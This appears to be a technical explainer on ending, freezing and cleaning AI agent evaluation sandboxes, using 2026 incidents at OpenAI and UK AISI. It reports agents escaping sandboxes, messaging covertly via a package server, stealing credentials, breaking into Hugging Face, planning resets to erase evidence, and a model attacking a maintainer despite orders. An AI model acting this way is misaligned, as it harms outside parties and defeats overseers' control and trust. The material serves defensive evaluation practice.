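# Stopping, Freezing, Resetting and Destroying AI Agent Test Environments, and Verifying That No State Remains

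## What an agent test environment contains and what counts as clean

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a shell (a command line) or a web browser. Companies and government institutes test agents by giving them tasks inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the agent's commands execute. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. During a run, the agent writes files, installs software, starts programs and sometimes stores data on machines outside the sandbox. Residual state is anything a run leaves behind that can affect a later run or the outside world. Evaluators try to remove it between runs, and how hard this is depends on what the environment contains and which outside systems the agent could access.

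### One run, from image to disposal

In a common kind of coding test, the agent receives a bug report for a Python project and has to repair the code, and the evaluators then run the project's own tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, works this way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. The harness is the software that starts the sandbox, passes messages between the model and its tools, and ends the run. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, is one example.

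The sandbox starts from an image, a stored, read-only template that holds the operating system's files, a Python installation and the faulty project. According to Inspect's *Sandboxes*, a guide for people who extend the framework, the harness downloads or builds images before the runs start because that work is resource-intensive. At the start of each run, it creates a new sandbox from the image, copies in any files the task needs and runs a setup script. Inspect's *Sandboxing* warns that an image's name can point to different contents after its publisher releases an update, and explains how to lock the version with a digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents.

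The model then generates a command, the harness runs it in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model generates the next command. The model usually runs on its provider's servers. In Inspect, the agent and scorer code also runs outside the sandbox, and only the operations it sends through a special interface run inside. Cutting the sandbox off from the network therefore does not disconnect the evaluation process.

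The run ends when the harness stops requesting actions from the agent. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, list the usual triggers: the agent reports that it has finished, or the run meets a success condition, a timeout or a limit on the number of actions. None of these requires activity in the sandbox to have stopped, so a command may still be running and a request to an outside service may still be queued.

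Next, a scorer (a program or another model) decides whether the run succeeded. A good scorer inspects what the agent changed. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends checking the simulated mail server's log instead of asking the model whether it sent an email.

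Scoring requires the agent's work but not a running agent, so some harnesses shut down the agent's side first. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build agents, copies the agent's files, halts its container and only then starts a separate environment for scoring. Halting the container matters because the scoring environment takes over the network address of the environment the agent had been using, and a leftover background process could otherwise reach it. *RecreationWorld* (2026), in which agents reconstruct existing applications, ends the agent's processes and freezes its files before scoring. If an isolation check fails, the benchmark voids the run rather than lowering the model's score.

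Finally, the harness either resets the environment to a specified starting state for another run or destroys it. The Inspect framework destroys each run's sandbox when the run ends, then removes anything left after all the runs have finished. If an operator interrupts the cleanup, anything not yet removed stays until someone deletes it with a separate command. Operators can also switch cleanup off, for example to examine a sandbox while debugging an agent.

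### What a sandbox shares with its neighbours

A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network. All containers on a computer, called the host, use the host's kernel, the core program of its operating system. Ubuntu's *Docker storage, networking, and logging* explains that in Docker, a common program for running containers, the image a container starts from consists of read-only layers, and each new container adds one writable layer on top. Changes the agent makes in the container's own file system go into that writable layer and are lost when it is deleted. Many containers can therefore start from one image without changing it.

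A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a microVM is a small VM that starts quickly. VMs on the same host share the physical hardware and the software that divides it among them. In *Agent Sandboxes*, Botha ranks microVMs as the strongest boundary and calls containers thin protection against agent-written code. Botha writes for Fly.io, which sells microVM sandboxes, so the ranking favours the publisher's product. But the ranking does follow from the fact that containers share a kernel, since a flaw in that kernel exposes every container on the host.

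Botha's point that isolation and permission are separate questions is more useful for cleanup. An agent that cannot escape its VM can still push code to the wrong branch of a repository or empty a cloud storage folder if it has the credentials. Stronger sandbox isolation has no effect on state that the agent had permission to create elsewhere.

### Five places where state remains

State can remain inside the sandbox, on the host and its hardware, in shared services, on the public internet or in other organisations' systems, and with the model.

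The leftovers inside the sandbox are files, installed packages, altered settings and running processes. They cause trouble when a harness reuses the sandbox. On some internal tests, Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history, the record of changes to a project's code, from earlier trials. Deleting the container removes these leftovers, but not those in the other four places.

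A Docker volume is storage kept on the host, outside any single container, so its data can outlast the container that wrote it. Several containers can use one volume at the same time, and Docker does not remove it automatically when the last of them stops. A host folder that the agent can write to is more dangerous than a volume. Inspect blocks such folders by default because a malicious agent could rewrite the configuration file that later sandboxes start from and give later runs more privileges than the evaluators intended. Old data can also remain in the hardware, in processor registers, memory and disk blocks, until something overwrites it.

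A shared service is a system that several sandboxes can reach, such as a package server, a cache or a database. If an agent uploads an altered library to an internal package server, the next agent to install that library gets the altered version, even in a new container. Casheekar and Tangirala reproduced the general mechanism with a small local web service. One run scheduled a delayed write to the service, and the write changed the next run's score, even though that run had started with fresh task data.

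An agent with internet access can also post files, open accounts or change data on machines the evaluators do not control and cannot reset. In July 2026, during an evaluation by OpenAI, an agent remained active across a series of short-lived sandboxes, using public services and rebuilding its tools. OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published accounts of the incident.

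The last place state can remain is the model and the software closest to it. Some agent programs save notes from one task for use in the next, and may store them outside the sandbox. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a measurement system that controls file resets and memory retention separately. The researchers gave Qwen, an open model, problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and between attempts they reset the task files but kept the agent's memory. Accuracy rose with one agent program, OpenCode, and fell with two others, OpenClaw and ZeroClaw. The researchers had also added instructions to use the memory, so the retained notes may not explain the whole change. Caches of earlier model requests can also outlast a run. If a developer trains a model on the records of its runs, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) may carry something from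 those runs into every later test.

### What "clean" means

An environment is clean, relative to a declared boundary, when a later run behaves as it would have had the earlier run never happened. Models give varying output even under identical conditions, so the comparison has to be between probabilities and not between two transcripts. With A as the earlier run and B as the later one, the condition is:

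P(behaviour of B | A ran, then cleanup) = P(behaviour of B | A never ran)

The boundary specifies which systems, and which routes from A to B, the claim covers. Without one, the claim would extend to the whole internet, and nobody could check it. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of how software agents manage their memory, guarantees isolation for files. It does not claim network isolation, because its containers need a connection to call a hosted model. One run could therefore find something that another had put online without violating the guarantee, and a reader who took "isolated" to cover the network would misinterpret the result.

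Some evaluators write an inventory instead. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests whether an agent's habit of agreeing with its user persists through saved files. It requires that no memory, skill (a saved set of instructions), profile, cache or runtime file from one run be visible to any later run. An inventory is easier to check than a statement about what would have happened, but it covers only the items somebody thought to list.

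A clean environment can contain files and memories that belong to the run. In that same benchmark, files are deliberately carried over from a first conversation to a follow-up because both are part of one run. The security test *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which the agent's memory already contains malicious rules or false facts, to see what the agent does with them. Such a run starts clean if the contamination is exactly what the test specifies and nothing remains from an earlier attempt.

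A reader therefore learns little from the statement "we cleaned up the environment" alone. Casheekar and Tangirala recommend that evaluators report what they restored, how they verified the restoration, and which conclusion the evidence supports. They reviewed the public documents of ten agent evaluations. Eight sets of documents included an explicit description of a reset or a deliberate decision to keep state, but only three included explicit evidence for counting runs as separate trials. A single reviewer coded the documents, and evaluators may follow better practices than they publish, but readers outside the organisation have only the documents to go on.

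### Confinement and object reuse

The underlying problem is much older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered how a customer who uses somebody else's program on private data can prevent it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program might keep the data until its owner next calls it, write a file for the owner to collect, or send a message. It might also encode the data in the bill for its services, or vary its load on the machine so that another program could read a signal in the changes of speed. Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication.

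In an agent test, the earlier run is the program that must not leak, and the later run is the possible recipient. Two of Lampson's rules apply well here. The first is that "a confined program must be memoryless", keeping nothing within itself from one use to the next. The second is that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. If a sandbox can reach a package server, evaluators must therefore either have grounds to trust the server to pass nothing between runs or clean the server as well. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, which is a good reason to declare a boundary rather than claim perfect isolation.

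A narrower rule grew out of security testing on shared computers. The National Computer Security Center's *Object Reuse Guide* reports that between about 1969 and 1973, testers noticed that these systems typically did not clear a user's working memory at the end of a session, so the next user could search the old contents. The US Department of Defense (1985) made a rule against this in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a standard for rating how well computer systems protect sensitive information. The rule, called object reuse, applies from class C2 upward. When a system gives storage to a new user, no information from a previous user's actions may be available there, even in encrypted form.

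The rule does not prescribe a method. Designers may clear storage when a user gives it up or when the next user receives it. They may also leave the old data in place if they guarantee that the new user can read only what that user has written. The definition of clean likewise allows old data to stay on a disk if no later run can reach it. Sanitization goes further by making the data unrecoverable, which matters when someone might take the disk away and examine it. The National Computer Security Center also warned that designers commonly forgot to clear registers that were new to a product or that programmers seldom used.

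Object reuse covers only part of what agent testing needs, because it concerns what a later user can read. Even if the next agent reads nothing its predecessor wrote, a leftover process can alter a file during the run, and a changed setting can give the agent extra privileges.

### Measurement and harm

Evaluators clean for two reasons, valid measurement and the prevention of harm, and these do not always call for the same action.

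Test results become less reliable when runs share state. Anthropic notes that leftover files, cached data or exhausted memory can make several runs fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent, and can inflate scores. In a 2026 case at the UK AI Security Institute, one agent left instructions and files that later runs found and used. Casheekar and Tangirala divide the measurement problem into outcome finality, meaning that nothing still pending can change a run's result, and cross-run separation, meaning that one run cannot change another's starting conditions or result.

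Harm concerns people and systems outside the test. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation* that the sandbox should both make results comparable and let researchers study dangerous behaviour without real-world consequences. For Li and colleagues, the harm an agent does lies in its effects on the environment, such as changed files, altered memory, transactions and messages to outsiders. Such effects, for example a working password on another company's server, can persist after the last run of a test, when there are no later scores to distort. Conversely, a text file with hints about the solution can spoil every later run without endangering anyone.

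Protecting the measurement and preventing damage require different remedies too. If two runs turn out to be connected, a statistician can count them as one unit and still report an honest result, but a statistical adjustment can't revoke a password. The two aims can also conflict over timing. Suppose an agent has requested a change to an outside system and the change has not yet taken effect. The evaluators should wait if they want to learn whether the agent succeeded, but preventing damage means canceling the request, which changes the result they were trying to measure. Casheekar and Tangirala conclude that safety needs controls separate from the rules that determine a score.

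## Stopping a run and everything it started

A run can end while its commands and requests are still active, so operators have to stop them separately on every machine those commands and requests have reached.

Telling an agent to stop is not enough, because it may carry on, and even if it stops it may leave its earlier work in place. In July 2026, an agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed that run with simulated tool results. They let the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, resume from a summary of its earlier work, to which they had added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such insertions, the model continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also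 added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. An operator would normally put such an order in the prompt, so the failure rate could differ in practice. Across the ten models in the replay, those that stopped attacking usually left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place.

### Why an idle process may not have finished

A computation spread over several processes has terminated only when every process is idle and no message is in transit. Suppose process A sends a request to process B and then goes idle. An operator who checks B before the request arrives, and then checks A, finds both idle, but the request is still in transit and will set B to work when it arrives.

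Dijkstra and Scholten (1980), in *Termination Detection for Diffusing Computations*, showed how to detect that a computation has finished when all the work spreads from one starting process. Every message must be acknowledged, and each process keeps a count, D, of the messages it has sent that have not been acknowledged. When an uninvolved process receives a message, it becomes involved and records the sender as its parent. It acknowledges that first message only when it is idle and its own D is 0, and then becomes uninvolved again. It acknowledges all other messages immediately. The computation is over when the starting process is idle and its D is 0.

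The method works because an involved process has not yet acknowledged its parent's message, so the parent's D is above 0. The parent therefore cannot have acknowledged its own parent's message, and so on back to the starting process. A message in transit also keeps its sender's D above 0.

In an agent test, the harness is the natural starting process, but the programs an agent writes do not follow this protocol. Many services also reply when they accept a request, well before they carry it out. Operators can still borrow the method's cautious default. If an acknowledgement never arrives, D stays above 0 and nobody declares the work finished. An operator can likewise treat any request as live until its end is confirmed.

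Inactivity is weak evidence that a run has stopped. In the July incident at OpenAI, the company's agents placed a script on Hugging Face's servers that fetched a file of commands every five seconds, according to OpenAI's technical report. The script may have been idle between fetches, and a check for activity at that moment would have missed it.

### The order of a full stop

**Blocking new model calls** prevents the model from choosing further actions. Otherwise, any program that can still reach the model can use it to choose its next action, even after the original harness has shut down. The block has to cover every version of the model. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all workloads using the family of research models behind most of the incident. On 29 July they shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) from the same family, which had been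 receiving little traffic.

**Stopping a run means ending the process and all its descendants.** On Linux, ending a process does not automatically end the processes it started. The system assigns them a new parent, so a download or a password-guessing program can keep running after the shell that launched it has ended. Ending a container's first process is more thorough, because the kernel then ends every other process in that container. Neither method ends programs on other machines. Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many computers, runs them in groups called pods. OpenAI's responders had to terminate six pods that agents had created outside their sandboxes.

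**Stopping a run includes cancelling its queued jobs and confirming the cancellation.** A queued job has no process to end, and it will execute later unless it is cancelled. In Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment, a delayed write executed this way and changed the next run's score. A cancellation request can also arrive after the job has begun, so the operator needs to check the job's final status, not just that the request was received. Some queues belong to other organizations, as when one of OpenAI's agents opened a draft code change in a Hugging Face repository and triggered an automated job on Hugging Face's systems that OpenAI could not simply cancel.

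**Cutting the network** stops any process that the previous steps missed from sending data or receiving instructions. Blocking direct internet access is not enough if the sandbox can still reach a service that has internet access. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet through an internal package server, Artifactory, so the company first blocked the sandboxes' access to that server and later removed it from the environment. Cancelling jobs before cutting the network lets the cancellations go through. But if an agent is actively harming outsiders, operators should isolate the machines first and send the cancellations over a separate connection.

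Stopping a run includes revoking its credentials, because a password or access token that an agent has posted elsewhere still works from any machine after the sandbox is gone. Revoking individual tokens isn't enough if someone has the signing key that the server uses to recognise valid ones, since they can make more. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found signing-key material left over from earlier activity and used it to make themselves a new administrator token. Operators have to replace a stolen signing key as well as the tokens made with it.

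**Preventing automatic restarts.** Harnesses often retry failed runs, and Kubernetes can replace a container that has stopped. If these mechanisms stay on, they may undo the earlier steps within seconds. A restart can also run code that the agent prepared. In July, one workload replaced a trusted image in the package server's cache with its own. If OpenAI's systems had started or restarted a container from that image, they could have run the agent's code automatically, although OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. It is safer to disable automatic restarts at the start and check at the end that they are still off.

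### Decisions to stop at OpenAI and AISI

On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI reported a port sweep, a systematic probe of which network services respond. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. They also found that agents were using the package server to post messages to each other and to reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

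Their evidence was ambiguous. The activity they saw was inside OpenAI's research environment, and an agent might plausibly probe networks during a hacking test. But passing messages between supposedly separate runs was not part of the test, and it threatened the results whether or not anyone outside was at risk.

The agents' activity put the package server out of service late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. The responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had internet access again and had set up a new message board. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident with the evaluation group METR, counted roughly 1,200 participating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. In the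 same period, agents broke into Hugging Face.

Ending the one run on 27 June would not necessarily have prevented this, because agents in later runs found a different flaw in the rebuilt server. Halting the whole evaluation until somebody had explained the message board would have been more likely to prevent it, but the people who could order a halt did not have the information. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had observed both message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

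The next alert came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from a company credential store, took control of a host machine and created an administrator account. On 20 July, OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from starting and removed it from the list of available evaluations.

AISI decided much faster. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found that a malicious code change had been submitted to a public project. They ended all the evaluation's runs and isolated the relevant machines within one hour of the alert. They also disabled internal access to the most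 capable models. OpenAI's own account of evaluations by outside testers also gives a time of roughly one hour from detection to containment.

AISI had an easier decision because its staff were dealing with a single evaluation and had clear evidence that an agent was acting against outsiders. It was weaker at detection. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, up to three days before the alert, and AISI noticed it through general security monitoring because it had no system designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. OpenAI's responders had a warning on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but did not treat it as a reason to stop.

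### Faster shutdown and its costs

OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations across the company, selecting them by type of workload, type of agent or evaluation task. Responders will probably need to combine these criteria. A halt limited to ExploitGym would have missed the training runs in which agents first exchanged messages through the package server. A halt limited to the main research model would have missed the agents that reused the signing key on 19 July, because they ran on a different model. A pod created by an agent may also have no label connecting it to any evaluation.

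OpenAI is extending monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, and severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, staff had let a run continue when the case was unclear. OpenAI also plans to specify who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. It is working on a way to terminate evaluations when paged staff do not respond, and eventually wants shutdown for severe problems to be fully autonomous.

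Half an hour is a long time at the speed these agents work. On 11 July, they went from first extracting internal configuration data from a Hugging Face server to posting live credentials on their message board in 26 minutes. Stopping them in time also depends on whether an alert is raised at all. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company had already used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors' detection of similar behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a harder case at Anthropic, whose monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one incident because the model's reasoning presented its actions as justified.

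More sensitive monitors and quicker pauses mean more interrupted runs. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the additional harm if a real incident continues, and C the cost of stopping a harmless run. If stopping prevents the additional harm, it has the lower expected cost when

pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H).

If H is 99 times C, stopping is worthwhile whenever the alert has more than a 1% chance of being real. For a coding test in a sealed sandbox, H may be little more than some spoiled scores, so investigating first makes sense. For an agent with internet access and its safety filters switched off, H includes harm to people outside the test, while C is usually some computing time and a delayed result.

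C grows with the breadth of the stop. AISI found unsanctioned actions in only 10 of its evaluation's 122 runs, so stopping an entire evaluation like this one can interrupt many normal runs. After its incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company reported significant costs and delays to its research. C is lower for a pause that keeps the run recoverable than for termination, which is a reason to pause by default when an alert is doubtful.

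If evaluators stop runs when agents misbehave and then leave those runs out of the totals, the results make the model look better behaved than it is. Evaluators should report how many runs they stopped and why.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require that large AI companies be able to stop their models from running, cut off users and shut systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take these measures after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the department would then verify. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. Companies would also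 have 15 days to report a covered incident.

The bill would do little for the kind of testing discussed here. It covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, but only if the computing used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. It also counts only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's flaws). The OpenAI agents were in a structured test, and the model that did most of the damage was never on sale. One could argue that the break-in at Hugging Face took place outside the test, but the bill's wording leaves this unclear.

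Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told *Reason* (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one Hugging Face pod to having high-level access across several clusters of machines, so an order that requires consultation between departments would probably come too late. But companies would have to maintain the shutdown capability in advance, and they could use it without waiting for an order. *Reason* also reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, but the published draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role.

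A larger gap is that the bill's list does not mention jobs already queued or credentials that an agent has obtained. The capabilities it lists concern the model and its users, and correspond to the first step of fully stopping a run.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9917. As of 26 November 2026 it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends and the newly elected members take their seats in January.

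## Freezing an environment and preserving evidence

Freezing an environment suspends everything running in it and leaves its contents in place. When an alert is doubtful, freezing disrupts the run less than ending it would, and it preserves evidence if the alert turns out to be real. When an operator kills a process, the kernel reclaims its memory and closes its network connections. Passwords, decrypted data and unfinished work often exist only in memory, so killing the process can permanently destroy them.

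### Freezing containers and virtual machines

Linux puts a container's processes in a control group, which the kernel uses to manage their resources. An operator can freeze the whole group, and the kernel then stops running those processes and any they have started. Docker's pause command works this way. Sending each process a stop signal is less reliable, because the process's parent can detect the stop and another process may be able to resume it.

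Freezing a container stops only the processes inside it. On 9 July 2026, an agent in OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation gained full control of the virtual machine (VM) around its sandbox. Freezing the container would not have stopped anything the agent had started elsewhere in the VM. In such a case, responders should pause the whole VM. The hypervisor, the program that runs VMs, then stops running the VM's virtual processors, which halts its kernel and every program on it.

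A frozen environment stays in the host's memory and is lost if the host loses power. Saving it requires writing the VM's memory, processor registers and device state to files and copying the disk before the VM resumes. A copy of the disk alone may lack recent file changes, because an operating system holds them in memory before writing them to disk. Firecracker, a widely used microVM program, saves the memory and device state, but the operator has to copy the disk.

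Storage limits how many sandboxes responders can save. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the METR and Redwood Research account of the July incident, reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of ExploitGym runs in parallel. Saving the memory of 10,000 sandboxes with 4 gigabytes each would take up to 40 terabytes, so responders would have to choose which sandboxes to keep.

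### CRIU and Kubernetes checkpoints

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) is an open-source program that saves running Linux processes to files and can later recreate them. It freezes a process and its descendants, then reads the kernel's records of their memory regions, open files and connections. It also inserts a small piece of code into each process to copy information that is hard to get from outside, then removes that code. To restore the processes, CRIU creates new ones with the original process IDs, reopens their files and puts their memory back.

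CRIU has some drawbacks as a forensic tool. By default it ends the original processes after copying them, so responders who want to keep the originals must change a setting. It generally records which files were open but not what they contained, so responders also need a separate copy of the disk. Checkpoints can fail on some processes, such as those using certain hardware or running under a debugger. CRIU also alters a process slightly by inserting code into it, whereas a hypervisor can copy a VM's memory without running anything inside the VM.

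Kubernetes introduced forensic container checkpointing, which relies on CRIU, as an experimental feature in 2022 and turned it on by default in 2024. An administrator sends a request to the kubelet, the Kubernetes program on the machine running the container. The system then writes an archive containing the processes' memory and the files changed since the container started. An investigator can move the archive to an isolated machine and examine it or restore it there several times.

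The original container keeps running after the checkpoint, and its processes are not notified of the copy. An investigator can therefore keep observing, but an agent that is harming outsiders can also continue, so responders have to stop it separately. The archive also omits storage mounted from outside the container, such as shared volumes.

Automatic cleanup can destroy a frozen environment. A frozen command returns no output, so the harness may time out, end the run and delete the sandbox. Kubernetes may also restart a frozen container that fails its health checks. Responders should disable both mechanisms before freezing the environment.

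### What keeps changing during a freeze

A freeze does not stop programs the agent has started on other machines. For example, the agents' script on Hugging Face's servers would have kept fetching commands whatever happened to the sandbox that created it. Requests already waiting at an outside service can also take effect during the freeze.

Machines connected to the environment may detect the interruption. When a container is frozen, the host's kernel continues to acknowledge incoming data until its buffers fill, so the connection may only seem slow. A paused VM acknowledges nothing, so its connections eventually time out. Other agents may also detect a freeze. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had set up background programs to send regular messages to a shared message board, so that the others would know a container had been reset when its messages stopped. Freezing the container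 would also have stopped the messages.

Real time keeps passing while an environment is frozen. When a container resumes, timers that expired during the freeze go off immediately. A resumed VM's clock may be hours behind until something corrects it. Either effect can change what the agent does next, so evaluators who let a paused run continue should report the pause with the run's score.

Access tokens expire according to the clock of the service that checks them. A token valid for an hour will have expired after a day's freeze, and a resumed agent may fail for that reason alone. Waiting for tokens to expire does not replace revoking them. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents obtained one-year access tokens for the company's package server, and anyone with a copy could have used one while the original sandbox was frozen.

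### The order of collection

Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, known to specialists as RFC 3227, advise collecting the most volatile evidence first. Their example order starts with processor registers and caches, then network tables, the list of processes and memory. Temporary file systems come next, followed by disks, remote logs, the physical configuration and network layout, and finally archives. For a sandbox in which an agent has misbehaved, the order could look like this:

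| Order | Evidence | Collection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Registers, memory, processes and open connections | Freeze the VM and save its memory from the host |
| 2 | Temporary files held in memory | Extract them from the saved memory, or copy them before ending the container |
| 3 | The container's writable layer, its volumes and the VM's disk | Make an exact copy and record its checksum, a fingerprint that reveals later changes |
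| 4 | The harness's transcript, model requests, and logs from package servers and network gateways | Export them from each service and note any difference between its clock and standard time |
| 5 | The image's digest, network rules and task settings | Save the versions in force during the run |
| 6 | Backups and older logs | Suspend their scheduled deletion |

A successful freeze stops the sandbox's memory and disk from changing, so the most urgent evidence to save may be outside the sandbox. A cache may discard old entries within hours, and other agents may still be deleting files. OpenAI's timeline for 19 July shows that pods and storage volumes created by agents were deleted 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, but it does not identify who deleted them. One responder can save the frozen memory while another exports the logs from outside the sandbox.

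Brezinski and Killalea also warn against shutting a machine down before all the evidence has been collected, since an attacker may have changed its shutdown scripts to destroy evidence. Disconnecting the network is also risky, because a program may wipe evidence when it detects that it is offline. Freezing the sandbox before disconnecting it prevents any such program inside it from running, though one on another machine can still react. If an agent is harming outsiders, isolating it still comes first.

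They also advise responders not to trust the programs on a compromised system, because those programs may produce false output. With a VM, responders can collect evidence from the host without using the agent's tools. If the agent has reached the host, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July, responders have to collect evidence from a layer below it, for example by having the cloud provider's systems copy the host's disk.

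Investigators should collect evidence before analysing it, since examining files can change them. They should keep one copy untouched, work on another, and record who has handled each copy and when. For an agent test, they should also record the model and harness versions used, because a different model can behave differently in the same saved sandbox.

### Preserving evidence or wiping it

In 2002, Brezinski and Killalea called reinstallation the "easy option" and archiving evidence the difficult one. Containers have made reinstallation even easier by comparison, because a harness can delete a sandbox and create another in seconds. Many harnesses do so after every run, so evidence is lost unless someone saves it first.

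Keeping everything is risky because a saved copy of memory can contain working passwords and encryption keys, and a saved disk can contain attack tools or other people's private data. The current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), recommends balancing quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly, and leaves each organisation to decide how.

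Responders usually copy the evidence, isolate the copy, restrict access to it, and rebuild the service elsewhere. OpenAI largely did this on 5 July, when its responders took the compromised package server offline and preserved its storage. They had a rebuilt server running less than six hours after opening the security incident. The new server started with an empty cache, so agents could no longer read the messages on the old one.

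Because responders preserved files instead of deleting them, OpenAI later had one of the clues that linked its investigation to Hugging Face's. Agents had stored the files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after a break-in on its own systems. Hugging Face had also seen the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation.

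The signing-key material that agents reused on 19 July had been left in the package server's live cache, where anyone on the network could read it without logging in. The means to decrypt the key and code for making new tokens were there too. The preserved copy of the old server was not involved. Copying the files to restricted storage and removing them from the cache would have kept the same evidence without giving later agents access to it.

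Revoking credentials removes much of the conflict, because a password is just as useful to an investigator after it stops working. Responders can immediately revoke the credentials they know about and keep the copy, but they may not find them all. OpenAI's agents encrypted some of the data they took and split it into pieces. A search for passwords would miss any hidden in such files, so it's safer to treat the whole archive as if it contained working credentials.

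Brezinski and Killalea recommend severely limiting access to evidence and having a way to detect unauthorised access. In agent testing, the limits have to apply to agents as well as people. Archives should be on storage that no sandbox, package server or evaluation account can reach, and investigators who restore a saved environment should do so without a network connection.

Restricting access can also hinder an investigation. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack. Wijk and colleagues could read what the model had done, but they could not run it to test how it would have behaved under different conditions. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not run it either.

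### Missing and altered records in the July investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. They also had 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, most of them fragments of files.

At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Of the fifteen messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could find the transcripts for only three. OpenAI later found six. The company then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

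They repeated the test with a new sample of 100 messages. This time they found the exact action behind 93 messages and identified the likely agent, but not the action, for six more. They concluded that their transcripts recorded a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Without a second, separate record to compare with the transcripts, they would have had no good way to estimate what was missing.

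Some transcripts ended too early. In one case, a background program that an agent had started earlier posted a message to the board about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript stopped. Wijk and colleagues think the agent was probably still running too, but it may have exited and left its container active.

Container resets caused other gaps. A reset returned the agent's memory and transcript to an earlier point but left its messages on the board, and one agent noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending some of its messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3–4% of what these agents did after finding the board. Some agents also considered triggering a reset to remove evidence from their transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, but a successful attempt could have erased the evidence that it happened.

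The message record was incomplete too, because it came from one area of the package server and agents had also communicated through other areas and outside services. OpenAI estimated that the record held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the server in that period. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of machines running the server. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the entries, but had no transcripts from 19 July to check this.

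The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing resources available, so the investigators estimated them from other clues and checked their method against exact timestamps for 20 actions. A harness that records the time of every action would make this estimation unnecessary.

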